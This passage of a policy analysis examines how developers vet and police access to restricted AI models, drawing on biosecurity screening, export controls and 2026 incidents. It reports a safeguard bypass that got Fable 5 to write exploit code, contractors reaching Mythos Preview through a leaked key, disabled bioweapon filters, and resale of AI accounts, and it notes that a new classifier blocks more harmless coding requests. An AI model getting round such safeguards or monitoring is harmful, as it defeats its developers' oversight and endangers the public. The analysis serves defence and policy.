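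The behaviour of Ivins's colleagues is an obvious objection to NSABB's trust in colleagues. The panel accused them of complacency because many saw him deteriorate, and saw the black eye he got in a drunken fall, but did nothing. NSABB had not been briefed on this part of the investigation, so it did not know how colleagues had behaved in the best-known case.

However, the decline the panel described came in his final months at the laboratory, years after the letters. Emails from before the attacks did show worsening mental-health problems, according to the Department of Justice, but it is much less clear that his colleagues saw enough in 2001 to justify removing him. The suspicion of Hatfill also shows that reports can be wrong, so they should lead to an inquiry rather than an automatic loss of access.

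Another part of the investigation provides better evidence for supervision. Ivins had sent some spores from his flask to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, where 42 people entered the room that held them. The FBI investigated the backgrounds of all 42 and found nothing remarkable. Investigators learned much more from the laboratory's working practices. It accounted for every minute of its researchers' time, and none of them was ever alone in the room. Records of entry and working hours also helped show that its staff could not have travelled to post the letters. By contrast, the Department of Justice treated Ivins's unusual hours in his Fort Detrick laboratory just before each mailing as evidence against him.

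The routine that would have made misuse difficult also helped investigators clear innocent people afterwards. It didn't depend on anyone's medical history or on a colleague's willingness to report a friend.

The government eventually combined the two approaches in its Tier 1 rules. The Defense Department also set stricter rules for its own laboratories, including the one where Ivins had worked, according to *Pathogen Security*. For university laboratories, *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* recommends that everyone with access watch colleagues for signs such as aggression, depression or high stress. These signs are common, and most people who show them need help and pose no danger to others.

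### A clean record under someone else's name

A records search is useful only if the person under review is the person named in the records. North Korea has exploited this weakness by placing its IT workers in remote jobs at American companies, often under identities stolen from Americans. Their wages help fund the North Korean government. According to US prosecutors, the workers have been hired by hundreds of companies. Accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running at home, so the workers seem to be logging in from inside the country.

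KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff in security, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer. It had held several video interviews, checked references and run a background check. The check came back clear because the stolen identity belonged to a real American with nothing serious on record. KnowBe4 discovered the problem only when its security software detected malware on the new employee's laptop.

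The background check's result was in a sense correct, but it was for the wrong person. The seller of F-16 parts in GAO's 2009 test had been similarly misled.

Fingerprints solve part of this problem. The FBI takes them for its Security Risk Assessment, so a convicted criminal can't easily pass by using the name of someone without a record. But a foreign worker who has never given fingerprints in the United States may have no record to match, so the search could find nothing even if the applicant is using a stolen name. A separate identity check has to come first, and it is most reliable when someone compares the applicant's face with a genuine document in person.

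AI programmes may not check the identity of everyone who gets access. Anthropic asks for identity details from the person who applies on an organisation's behalf, but its published rules don't list a similar check for each colleague who later receives access. At the Red Team tier, that could be more than 70 people. Anthropic relies on the organisation to know who these colleagues are, and a firm that hires remotely may be wrong about one of them.

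### When organisations screen their own staff

For its two higher cyber tiers, Anthropic accepts an organisation's own statement that it runs background checks. The published requirements don't specify which records the organisation must search, how recent the search must be, what result should disqualify someone or whether the search must be repeated. A company that ran one commercial search on each employee years ago could probably make this statement truthfully. KnowBe4 probably could have too on the day it hired the North Korean worker.

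In the select-agent system, the FBI runs the background check itself, applies the same legal criteria to everyone, and gets an alert if an approved person is later arrested. The government leaves the suitability assessment for Tier 1 agents to laboratories, much as AI developers leave screening to their customers, but it also inspects those laboratories. An AI developer that accepts a customer's attestation has none of these protections unless it arranges them separately.

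How much this matters depends on how many misusers have a record to find. In the earlier example, one employee in 1,000 would misuse the model, and a team of 75 had about a 7% chance of including at least one misuser. The table shows what happens if the organisation screens everyone and refuses each misuser who has a disqualifying record. The shares in the first column are invented.

| Share of misusers with a disqualifying record | Chance that a screened team of 75 includes a misuser |
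|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| One in five | 5.8% |
| Half | 3.7% |

If screening catches one in five would-be misusers or fewer, an organisation that falsely claims to screen its staff adds less than two percentage points to the risk. The developer would then gain little from auditing the claim and would do better to put the effort into supervision. If screening catches closer to half, failing to screen would roughly double the risk, and an audit would be worth much more. There is no good estimate of this share for AI misuse. Ivins, if he was guilty, had no criminal record to find, and the North Korean workers used clean identities, but a few famous cases are a poor guide because they rarely include people whom screening stopped.

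A developer could still make the attestation more informative with little extra work by asking how the organisation confirms the identity of remote staff, when it last searched their records, and who receives reports about worrying behaviour. The answers would still be self-attested, but an organisation without a serious screening process would find these questions harder to answer than a tick-box. The developer could then call a few organisations each year and ask them to show how they screened one or two approved users.

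## Does screening by nationality or government list work?

Background screening examines a person's history. Governments also restrict access to technology by citizenship, regardless of that history, and by lists of named companies and people. The United States has used both methods for decades to control exports, and in June 2026 it applied export law to two AI models.

### How the rules work

The Commerce Department treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, their employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to China. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes the main exemptions, which cover permanent residents of the United States and research that will be published. Research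 that would require a licence at a company may therefore be open to a Chinese graduate student at a university.

The employer applies to the Commerce Department for a licence and supplies the person's CV, visa type and list of publications. The Defense, State and Energy departments can also review the application. Almost every licence comes with security conditions, such as a ban on using powerful computers unsupervised.

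Exporters check each new customer's name against restricted-party lists, usually with software. The best known is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals that exporters need a licence to supply with specified goods. The check is cheap, and a match is stronger evidence of risk than a foreign passport, because an official had a specific reason to add that name. But the check finds only customers who appear under a listed name.

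Commerce can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, even where the published rules require none. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters usually concern specific customers, and the government keeps them private, but public restrictions on the same customers often follow.

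### What auditors found in deemed-export controls

In the 2001 fiscal year, Commerce approved 822 applications for deemed-export licences and rejected three. Chinese citizens accounted for 73% of the approvals. The refusal rate, just under 0.4%, is close to the FBI's rate for people who work with select agents and is just as hard to interpret. With deemed exports, though, the government openly relied on the conditions attached to each licence. Defense officials told GAO that they would have recommended rejecting many of the applications if the licences had not carried those conditions.

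Hardly anyone checked whether employers followed the license conditions. Commerce staff rarely visited companies and mostly just confirmed that they had sent in their security procedures. Officials said the licensing system relied on companies being honest. They also thought some conditions were impossible to enforce, because their staff weren't trained to measure the features on a semiconductor and couldn't monitor what a foreign engineer discussed with colleagues. Officials at Defense and State assumed Commerce was enforcing the conditions.

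GAO also examined how Commerce looked for employers that had never applied. Commerce analysts screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad and referred 160 cases, about one in 340, to field offices. Commerce could not provide complete information on the outcomes of these cases. It did not screen people already in the country who changed their visa status to take a job. At least 15,000 people from "countries of concern" changed their status that year to work in science and technology.

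Commerce replied that it had an effective monitoring process and visited selected firms, but GAO found no evidence of visits to check deemed-export conditions. Commerce also objected that GAO's "countries of concern" put Israel, an American ally, in the same group as Iraq, which the United States then classed as a sponsor of terrorism. That complaint is fair, and it applies to nationality screening in general, because a category broad enough to include both countries is little help in judging an individual engineer.

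Nine years later the controls were weaker in some ways. GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) found that Commerce had screened only 150 visa applications in the 2009 fiscal year, because it had switched to following leads and intelligence. In 2006 Commerce had set up a programme to monitor licence conditions, but it dropped the programme after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. From 2004 to 2009 the government approved about 1.05 million skilled-work visas in high-technology fields for citizens of 13 countries of concern, while Commerce licensed technology transfers to 3,178 people from those countries, or one for every 330 visas. Many of the jobs needed no licence, so the gap isn't a count of violations, but if even a small share of the unlicensed cases did need one, they would outnumber the licensed cases.

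Over the same six years, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for giving foreign nationals unauthorised access. The rules also affected people who had done nothing wrong. On Commerce's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing them before telling the agency it no longer needed to apply.

### The professor who shared the data

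The best-known conviction for sharing technology with foreign students is that of John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. He was convicted under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military technology, rather than Commerce's deemed-export rule, but the principle is the same. Roth consulted for a local company developing plasma devices to help steer military drones. The US Air Force paid for the work, and the contract barred foreign nationals from it.

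Roth proposed two of his graduate students for the project anyway, one American and one Chinese. Judge Boyce Martin (2011), in *USA v. John Roth, et al*, describes how the company tried to follow the rules by having the American handle controlled data at the company while the Chinese student worked at the university without it. But Roth did not think the Chinese student had to be kept from the data, and the student eventually got the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student also had access to a test device built for the project.

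Roth then proposed replacing the Chinese student with the Iranian one. The company resisted, and Roth took the matter to the university, whose export-control officer concluded that the data was controlled. She warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. He went in May 2006 with project reports in printed copies and on a flash drive, and had the Chinese student send him another paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

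A jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts in 2008, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. He received a four-year prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. He later won a new sentencing hearing because the Supreme Court had narrowed the fraud law behind one of the counts, according to Export Law Blog's *New Sentencing Hearing Scheduled for Professor Roth*.

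In this case, the nationality rule helped Roth's business partner and the university's officer recognise the problem, and both objected. It didn't keep the students from getting access because Roth, who had approved access, was an American who disagreed with the rule. In an AI programme, this would be diversion by an approved user, which checking that user's citizenship could not have prevented. The court's account also contains no claim that either student went looking for military secrets or gave any to a government. The case proves that Roth broke the rule, but it is weak evidence that the students' nationality made them dangerous.

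### AI chips sold through intermediaries

The US requires a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, but a company elsewhere can get around the rule by buying the chips and passing them on. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compared five federal prosecutions over equipment from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The court records describe companies that looked legitimate, transit points in South-East Asia and relabelled goods.

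The most recent official evidence is an indictment from December 8, 2026, which charges three defendants with conspiring to divert U.S. technology to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). One defendant is a Chinese electronics executive accused of working on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and of conspiring with other businessmen to divert servers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations. Prosecutions also cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they can't show what share of smuggled chips gets through.

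A seller that checks buyers against a list of names won't catch an intermediary that the government hasn't yet connected to China. Nobody had a reason to list the front company in the 2009 covert purchases either. The Commerce Department has said it will require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, except for some businesses headquartered in the United States. This should catch more intermediaries, but every other non-exempt buyer in those countries will have to go through the same process.

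Access to an AI model is easier to pass on than a server because there is nothing to ship or relabel. Resellers have already passed on access to Claude.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general sale and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in any country. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

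Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained, it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Most customers had never shown Anthropic an identity document, and its identity check accepts driving licences, which often don't record citizenship. So an order aimed at foreigners locked out Americans as well. In its client advice *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

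#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government did not publish the letter, which Anthropic said gave no specific details of the security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One was Commerce's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

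Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and saying it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all releases of advanced models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

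Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested reproduced the exploit, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, provided some outside support. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models didn't also present, according to Matt O'Brien's Associated Press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

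If the bypass was dangerous, barring foreigners was an odd response, because the order left the flaw in place for everyone who still had access. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and a foreign intelligence service could have used it through an American's account. The order would still have had some value, because it would have made foreign misuse less convenient.

#### The legal objections

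Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order. For years the department had told companies that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet was not an export, as long as they didn't hand over its code or technology. Mayer Brown cites three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the department's website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters don't think the department has that power now.

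Commerce had also not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce, covered only model weights. The military-intelligence ground was also a poor fit for the order's scope, because those rules name particular countries, whereas the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, whatever they were doing. Mayer Brown did think the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

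One customer, Legion LegalTech, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority.

#### How the models came back

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while its international partners had to wait for access.

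After two weeks, the government had in effect switched from screening users by nationality to screening them by institution. An Indian or French engineer at an approved company could now use Mythos, the more permissive model, while an American outside the approved group couldn't use even Fable, which the second letter did not mention.

Commerce withdrew the order altogether on June 30, and Fable returned to general sale the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safety classifier. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

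According to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for its tests. The government hasn't explained how much each of these counted, so it's unclear whether the classifier alone ended the order. But the classifier was the only part of the settlement that dealt directly with the reported bypass, and it applies to every Fable user regardless of nationality.

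### Customers approved by the administration

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day that Mythos 5 came back. At the administration's request, it limited the model to about 20 customers, which the administration had approved and OpenAI did not name. OpenAI did not think the model crossed the company's own risk threshold. It called the arrangement temporary and said "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight."

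President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary process in which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, using classified tests. "Trusted partners" can also get early access, but the law firm A&O Shearman says the order gives no criteria for choosing them. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

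Accounts differ on how voluntary this is. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same story, a White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval.

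The administration finished a detailed framework in August and showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed a few provisions, including high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them. It remained unclear which partners would qualify, or whether allied governments could.

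In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the whitelist as perhaps among the most sought-after in corporate America. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The White House still had not released the framework on September 10 (CBS News, 2026). No later report appears to show its release, and in early December there were still no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

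Without criteria, it is hard to tell whether the list is effective. Even if nobody on it misused a model, that would be weak evidence, because a very short list will probably contain no misusers however officials choose it. If one applicant in 1,000 would misuse a model, 20 applicants chosen at random would have a 98% chance of including no misusers. The list does exclude nearly everyone, and a company left off it can't find out which requirement it failed to meet.

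### What nationality predicts about misuse

Nationality could plausibly predict misuse, because a government may pressure its citizens, especially those with family at home, or recruit them before they travel. But no public data show how much more likely the citizens of any country are to misuse an AI model. Export enforcement records don't provide this either. Most of the US Commerce Department's penalties for deemed exports between 2004 and 2009 involved citizens of three countries, but the licence rules focus on citizens of countries of concern, so most violations would involve those citizens even if they were as honest as everyone else.

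In the earlier worked example, 10 of the 10,000 applicants would misuse access. Suppose that 2,000 of the applicants are citizens of countries the developer bars. The table gives a rough idea of the downside of barring them if, compared with the other applicants, misuse is equally common among them, five times as common, or 20 times as common. These ratios are invented.

| Misuse among barred nationalities, compared with others | Misusers barred, out of 10 | Honest applicants barred | Honest applicants barred per misuser |
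|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 2 | 1,998 | 999 |
| 5 times as common | 5.6 | 1,994 | 359 |
| 20 times as common | 8.3 | 1,992 | 239 |

Even in the last row, where nationality is a very strong predictor, the ban refuses about four times as many honest people for each misuser it refuses as the individual check does in the original example. The developer would do much better to treat nationality as a reason for a closer look. Commerce did something like this with deemed-export licences in 2001. It approved nearly all the Chinese engineers whose employers applied, but it considered each engineer's circumstances, including whether they had family in the United States or planned to stay.

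A ban also misses people in ways the table doesn't include. It has no effect on citizens, such as Roth or, if he was guilty, Bruce Ivins. A hostile government that expects a nationality check can use someone with the right passport, or a stolen identity, as North Korea's IT workers do. The honest foreigners it excludes are unlikely to do either, so a nationality rule is probably least effective against the most serious adversaries.

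The people and companies wrongly excluded in June were often ones that American security depends on. They included Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom presumably worked on the models' safeguards, and the foreign companies in Project Glasswing. A nationality bar would also be a further obstacle for foreign researchers, many of whom already face visa delays.

### What governments know that companies don't

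The best argument for government lists is that intelligence agencies know things about applicants that no developer could discover. A developer can confirm that a trading company in Malaysia is registered, has a website and employs real engineers, but it can't intercept the company's messages or ask an informant who really owns it. If an agency knows that the company buys for a foreign military, a one-line warning would be more useful than all of the developer's own checks. "Is informed" letters usually work this way, which is why they can catch customers whose paperwork is perfect.

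The argument for government lists is strongest when they name people to refuse. Intelligence agencies look for dangerous people, but they don't learn from that work which small security firms are good at finding flaws in hospital software. Anthropic and OpenAI can better judge that from the evidence applicants send them. Governments do know which companies run power grids and banks, so it was reasonable for officials to pick the approved group for Mythos 5 in June. It is much less clear that they should decide which penetration testers or academics get access.

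An agency that explains why it listed a front company may expose its source, and the company could then reopen under another name. But the government can keep its evidence about a particular applicant secret and still publish the general grounds for refusal, as it does for select agents. People who are refused access to select agents can also appeal, and some have won. Intelligence about companies probably contains similar mistakes, and a developer that receives only a name can't spot them.

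## What happens to access after approval?

Each approval gives someone a login or key, which can end up with a person the developer never vetted. The developer's suppliers also need access, and they often get it without the vetting that customers go through. The best-documented leak of a restricted model in 2026 came through a supplier.

### The Mythos Preview leak

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, based on documents and one unnamed person. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is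 little reason to doubt that the group had access.

The other details depend more on the source's word. One forum member reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group located the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly avoided security work so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, and used the model for tasks such as building simple websites. A member also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the group still had access when the story came out.

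CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic had confirmed only that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through one of the outside vendors that help it develop models. At the time, the company had found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor's environment.

Anthropic published the results of the investigation in its August Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the disclosure. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which produce and grade training material, had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable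 for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took customer data or the model's weights.

This is almost certainly the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the access through a vendor all match. Bloomberg's source said the method involved a contractor's existing credentials and some guesswork, while Anthropic described a software flaw and a key. Anthropic's account also supports part of the claim about other models, though it's unclear whether any of those were unreleased.

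#### Could better vetting have prevented it?

No check on the organisations in Project Glasswing could have prevented this leak, because the contractors didn't get in through any of them. Leaks from large institutions are still a reasonable worry. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

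Stricter vetting of the vendors' staff might have helped a little. Anthropic had left that job to the vendors, and according to the Risk Report, many of them couldn't have screened out even people trying to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. But the group described its motive as curiosity. Curious people usually have genuine passports and clean records, and these contractors already had legitimate work on Anthropic's models. Blocking keys issued through a data-labelling platform from accessing Mythos would probably have been more effective.

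The same Risk Report disclosed a much larger gap on these platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback vendors. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had vetted none of these people, and it acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

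Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, even though the first search relied on a model. It is weaker evidence about how well the gate was designed, because any misuser who took one of these jobs would never have had to fill in an application form.

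Rep. Latta's office in the US House of Representatives pointed out in a letter that the April incident was not a theft of model weights. That limited the damage because Anthropic could switch off the key, an option Meta did not have with LLaMA.

### The Sora protest

Approved users sometimes share access on purpose. In 2024 OpenAI invited several hundred artists to test Sora, its video generator, before release. On November 26 some of them published a web page that let anyone make videos through their access. In an open letter, they accused the company of using artists for unpaid testing and publicity. OpenAI suspended access for all the testers after about three hours.

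The artists were who they said they were, and OpenAI had chosen them itself. They objected to how the company ran the programme, which an entry check could hardly have predicted. The same could happen with a security model if an approved researcher fell out with the developer or came to believe that everyone should have the model.

OpenAI found out quickly because the artists wanted attention. The Mythos group wanted to stay hidden and kept its access for two weeks. Anyone selling access would presumably want to stay hidden too.

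### The trade in accounts

There is a busy market in unauthorised access to AI models. Okta, an American company that sells sign-in software, investigated it in 2026 and found more than half a dozen services advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms. Okta thought these were a small fraction of the total, and that Chinese-language services were more numerous and much larger. Sellers typically charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some customers want the discount, while others live in countries where the developer doesn't sell access.

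Many services pool accounts opened to collect free credits and route customers' requests through them. Two services accidentally exposed their user numbers, and each had fewer than 1,000 users. Some sellers also offer stolen accounts. One seller told Okta that accounts created for sale were better because providers were more likely to shut down stolen ones, but that seller had a history of cheating customers. Buyers may also pay for an advanced model and get a cheaper one.

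None of Okta's cases involved a vetted account. The services offered Claude Opus and Sonnet models and an OpenAI coding model, all available to ordinary customers. They did not offer Mythos. No public report appears to describe the sale of an account vetted for a gated model, so it is unclear how often such sales happen.

Judging by the existing trade, identity checks would hinder the distillation networks and resellers that rely on free credits, because both need a steady supply of new accounts. Stealing or renting a single approved account would still be worthwhile if a buyer wanted it for a particular attack and would pay well. Unlike a thief, an approved person who rents out an account risks losing access and has given the developer a verified name.

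### Making access harder to pass on

Anthropic and OpenAI use several controls that apply after approval. Most of them deal with theft better than with willing sharing.

#### Sign-in

Ordinary multi-factor authentication often uses a code sent to a phone, which a fake login page can capture along with the password. Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a passkey or a physical security key, which responds only to the genuine site and leaves the user no code to give away. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its two upper cyber tiers and extends the requirement to Defense Access on December 15, 2026. Okta had not seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That is encouraging, but Okta sells passkey products, and fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while so many services accept weaker methods.

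This control would have done little to prevent the Mythos leak or the Sora protest. The contractors in the Mythos leak reportedly started with a real contractor's credentials and, by Anthropic's account, obtained a key, while the artists in the Sora protest gave their access away.

#### Keys

Anyone with a copy of an API key can use it, which makes keys easy to steal or sell. Until December 15, Defense Access on Anthropic's developer console accepts only keys that expire within seven days. After that it accepts no keys, and customers' software must prove its identity through the organisation's own cloud or login system, which issues a temporary credential. The two upper tiers already require administrators to turn keys off in the console. That is stricter than the application form, where organisations attest only that they replace keys every seven days.

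Shorter key lifetimes can greatly reduce how long a thief has access. In the worked example, nine approved accounts are diverted each year. If each diversion lasted two weeks, as with Mythos Preview, the total would be 126 days of unauthorised use. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average, so the total would fall to about 32 days. This assumes that the thief can't get the next key. At the vendors in April, contractors could presumably have used the same flaw to get a new key each week until somebody fixed it.

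#### Caps on users

Anthropic's console enforces the user caps on its two upper tiers. Every administrator counts towards the cap, and if an organisation exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose the programme's access until the organisation is back within the cap. If one in 1,000 employees is a misuser, as in the earlier example, lowering the number of users from 75 at the Red Team tier to 25 at Specialized Access reduces the chance of including at least one misuser from about 7% to 2.5%. Defense Access has no default cap.

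A cap applies to accounts, though, so three colleagues who share a login use only one place. The cap also doesn't help much if an organisation picks its users carelessly. Anthropic advises customers to treat each grant like any other privileged access and to give the higher tiers only to staff who need them for their work.

#### Approved network addresses

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key should not work from any other address. The list would not stop an employee from misusing the model at the office, and it might not stop an intruder who had broken into the company's network. It is hard to say whether such a list would have stopped the Mythos leak, since the contractors got access through a vendor's environment that Anthropic had reason to trust.

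Daybreak's reduced refusals are off by default, so a company is less likely to expose them by accident, for example through a public chatbot. OpenAI's contract bans reselling access or passing it on, but OpenAI has to notice breaches to enforce the ban.

### Noticing misuse and withdrawing access

If sharing gets past these controls, the developer has to detect it from how people use the model. A request to examine a piece of software may look harmless on its own but, as one of 500 requests over a month, may look like part of an attack on a particular company. Developers need stored records of requests to see the pattern.

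By August Anthropic was moving towards keeping 30 days of records for its most capable models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, highlights one reason for this. Anthropic said it had seen people use compromised accounts or keys to attack the customers who owned them, and that it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is the best available evidence that retained logs catch stolen access, but it comes from the company itself and doesn't show how many similar attacks the company missed.

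The vendor incidents are evidence on the other side. An outsider's tip, not Anthropic's monitoring, exposed the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview. In the longer failure, the setting that disabled the biological filters also stopped the system recording what they would have flagged, so no reviewer saw it. Both failures happened on vendor platforms, which may have had weaker monitoring than customers' accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) reported no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in the cyber cases it studied. But the contractors had used Mythos without permission in April, so an absence of reported attacks doesn't mean that only approved people had access.

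Some customers have good reasons not to let a developer store their data, which may include details of unrepaired flaws in their own systems. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the cyber programme internally without data retention. Anthropic has also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible organisations will be able to keep the data in cloud storage they control, but the system is not yet generally available. OpenAI requires customers that use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention to set up a feature called Private Safety Processing.

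Developers can withdraw access quickly once they know there is a problem. Anthropic responded within 90 minutes in April, and it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the US government's order in June, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. But before the April response, the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. An instant response would have shortened that period by less than 1%, while finding the problem a week earlier would have halved it.

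### Tested controls and promised ones

No one appears to have published an independent covert test of these controls on a gated AI model. The available evidence comes from incidents, the developers' own statements and studies of other kinds of accounts. The table separates the controls that software or the developer enforces from those that depend on trusting the customer.

| Control | Who makes sure it happens | Evidence so far |
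|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | The customer attests to it at Anthropic | Good evidence for multi-factor authentication on office accounts, but none from gated models |
| Expiring or banned keys | Anthropic's console enforces the limit | No published test |
| User caps | Anthropic's console counts places and suspends access | No published test; can't detect shared logins |
| Approved network addresses | OpenAI checks the setup for GPT-6 Cyber | No published test |
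| Retained logs | The developer, with exemptions for some customers | Anthropic reports catching several attacks; an outside tip exposed the Mythos leak |
| Ban on resale or outside use | The customer promises | No published test on vetted accounts |
| Withdrawal | The developer | Worked within hours in the Mythos and Sora cases, once the developer knew |

With fairly little effort, a developer could test how well it detects shared logins. It could ask ten approved customers to each lend a login to an investigator, with everyone's permission, and record how many cases its monitoring team noticed and how long that took. If the team missed most of them, or took a month to notice, the developer would know that its promise to withdraw access offered much less protection than it seemed to. The investigator could do harmless security work during the test instead of attacking anything.

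### Giving users the result instead of the model

A developer can avoid some of these problems by not letting customers prompt the model, as Anthropic does with its code scanner, Claude Security. The scanner lists each flaw with a category and ratings for severity and confidence, and a person has to approve every patch it suggests. Customers who want to work on a fix interactively can use only the models they already had access to.

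Someone who steals a login to a product like this can't direct the model, but they may still learn something useful, because a detailed description of a flaw saves an attacker some work. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it confirms ownership. If a thief could scan somebody else's code, the product would be safer than direct access to the model but could still be used to cause harm.

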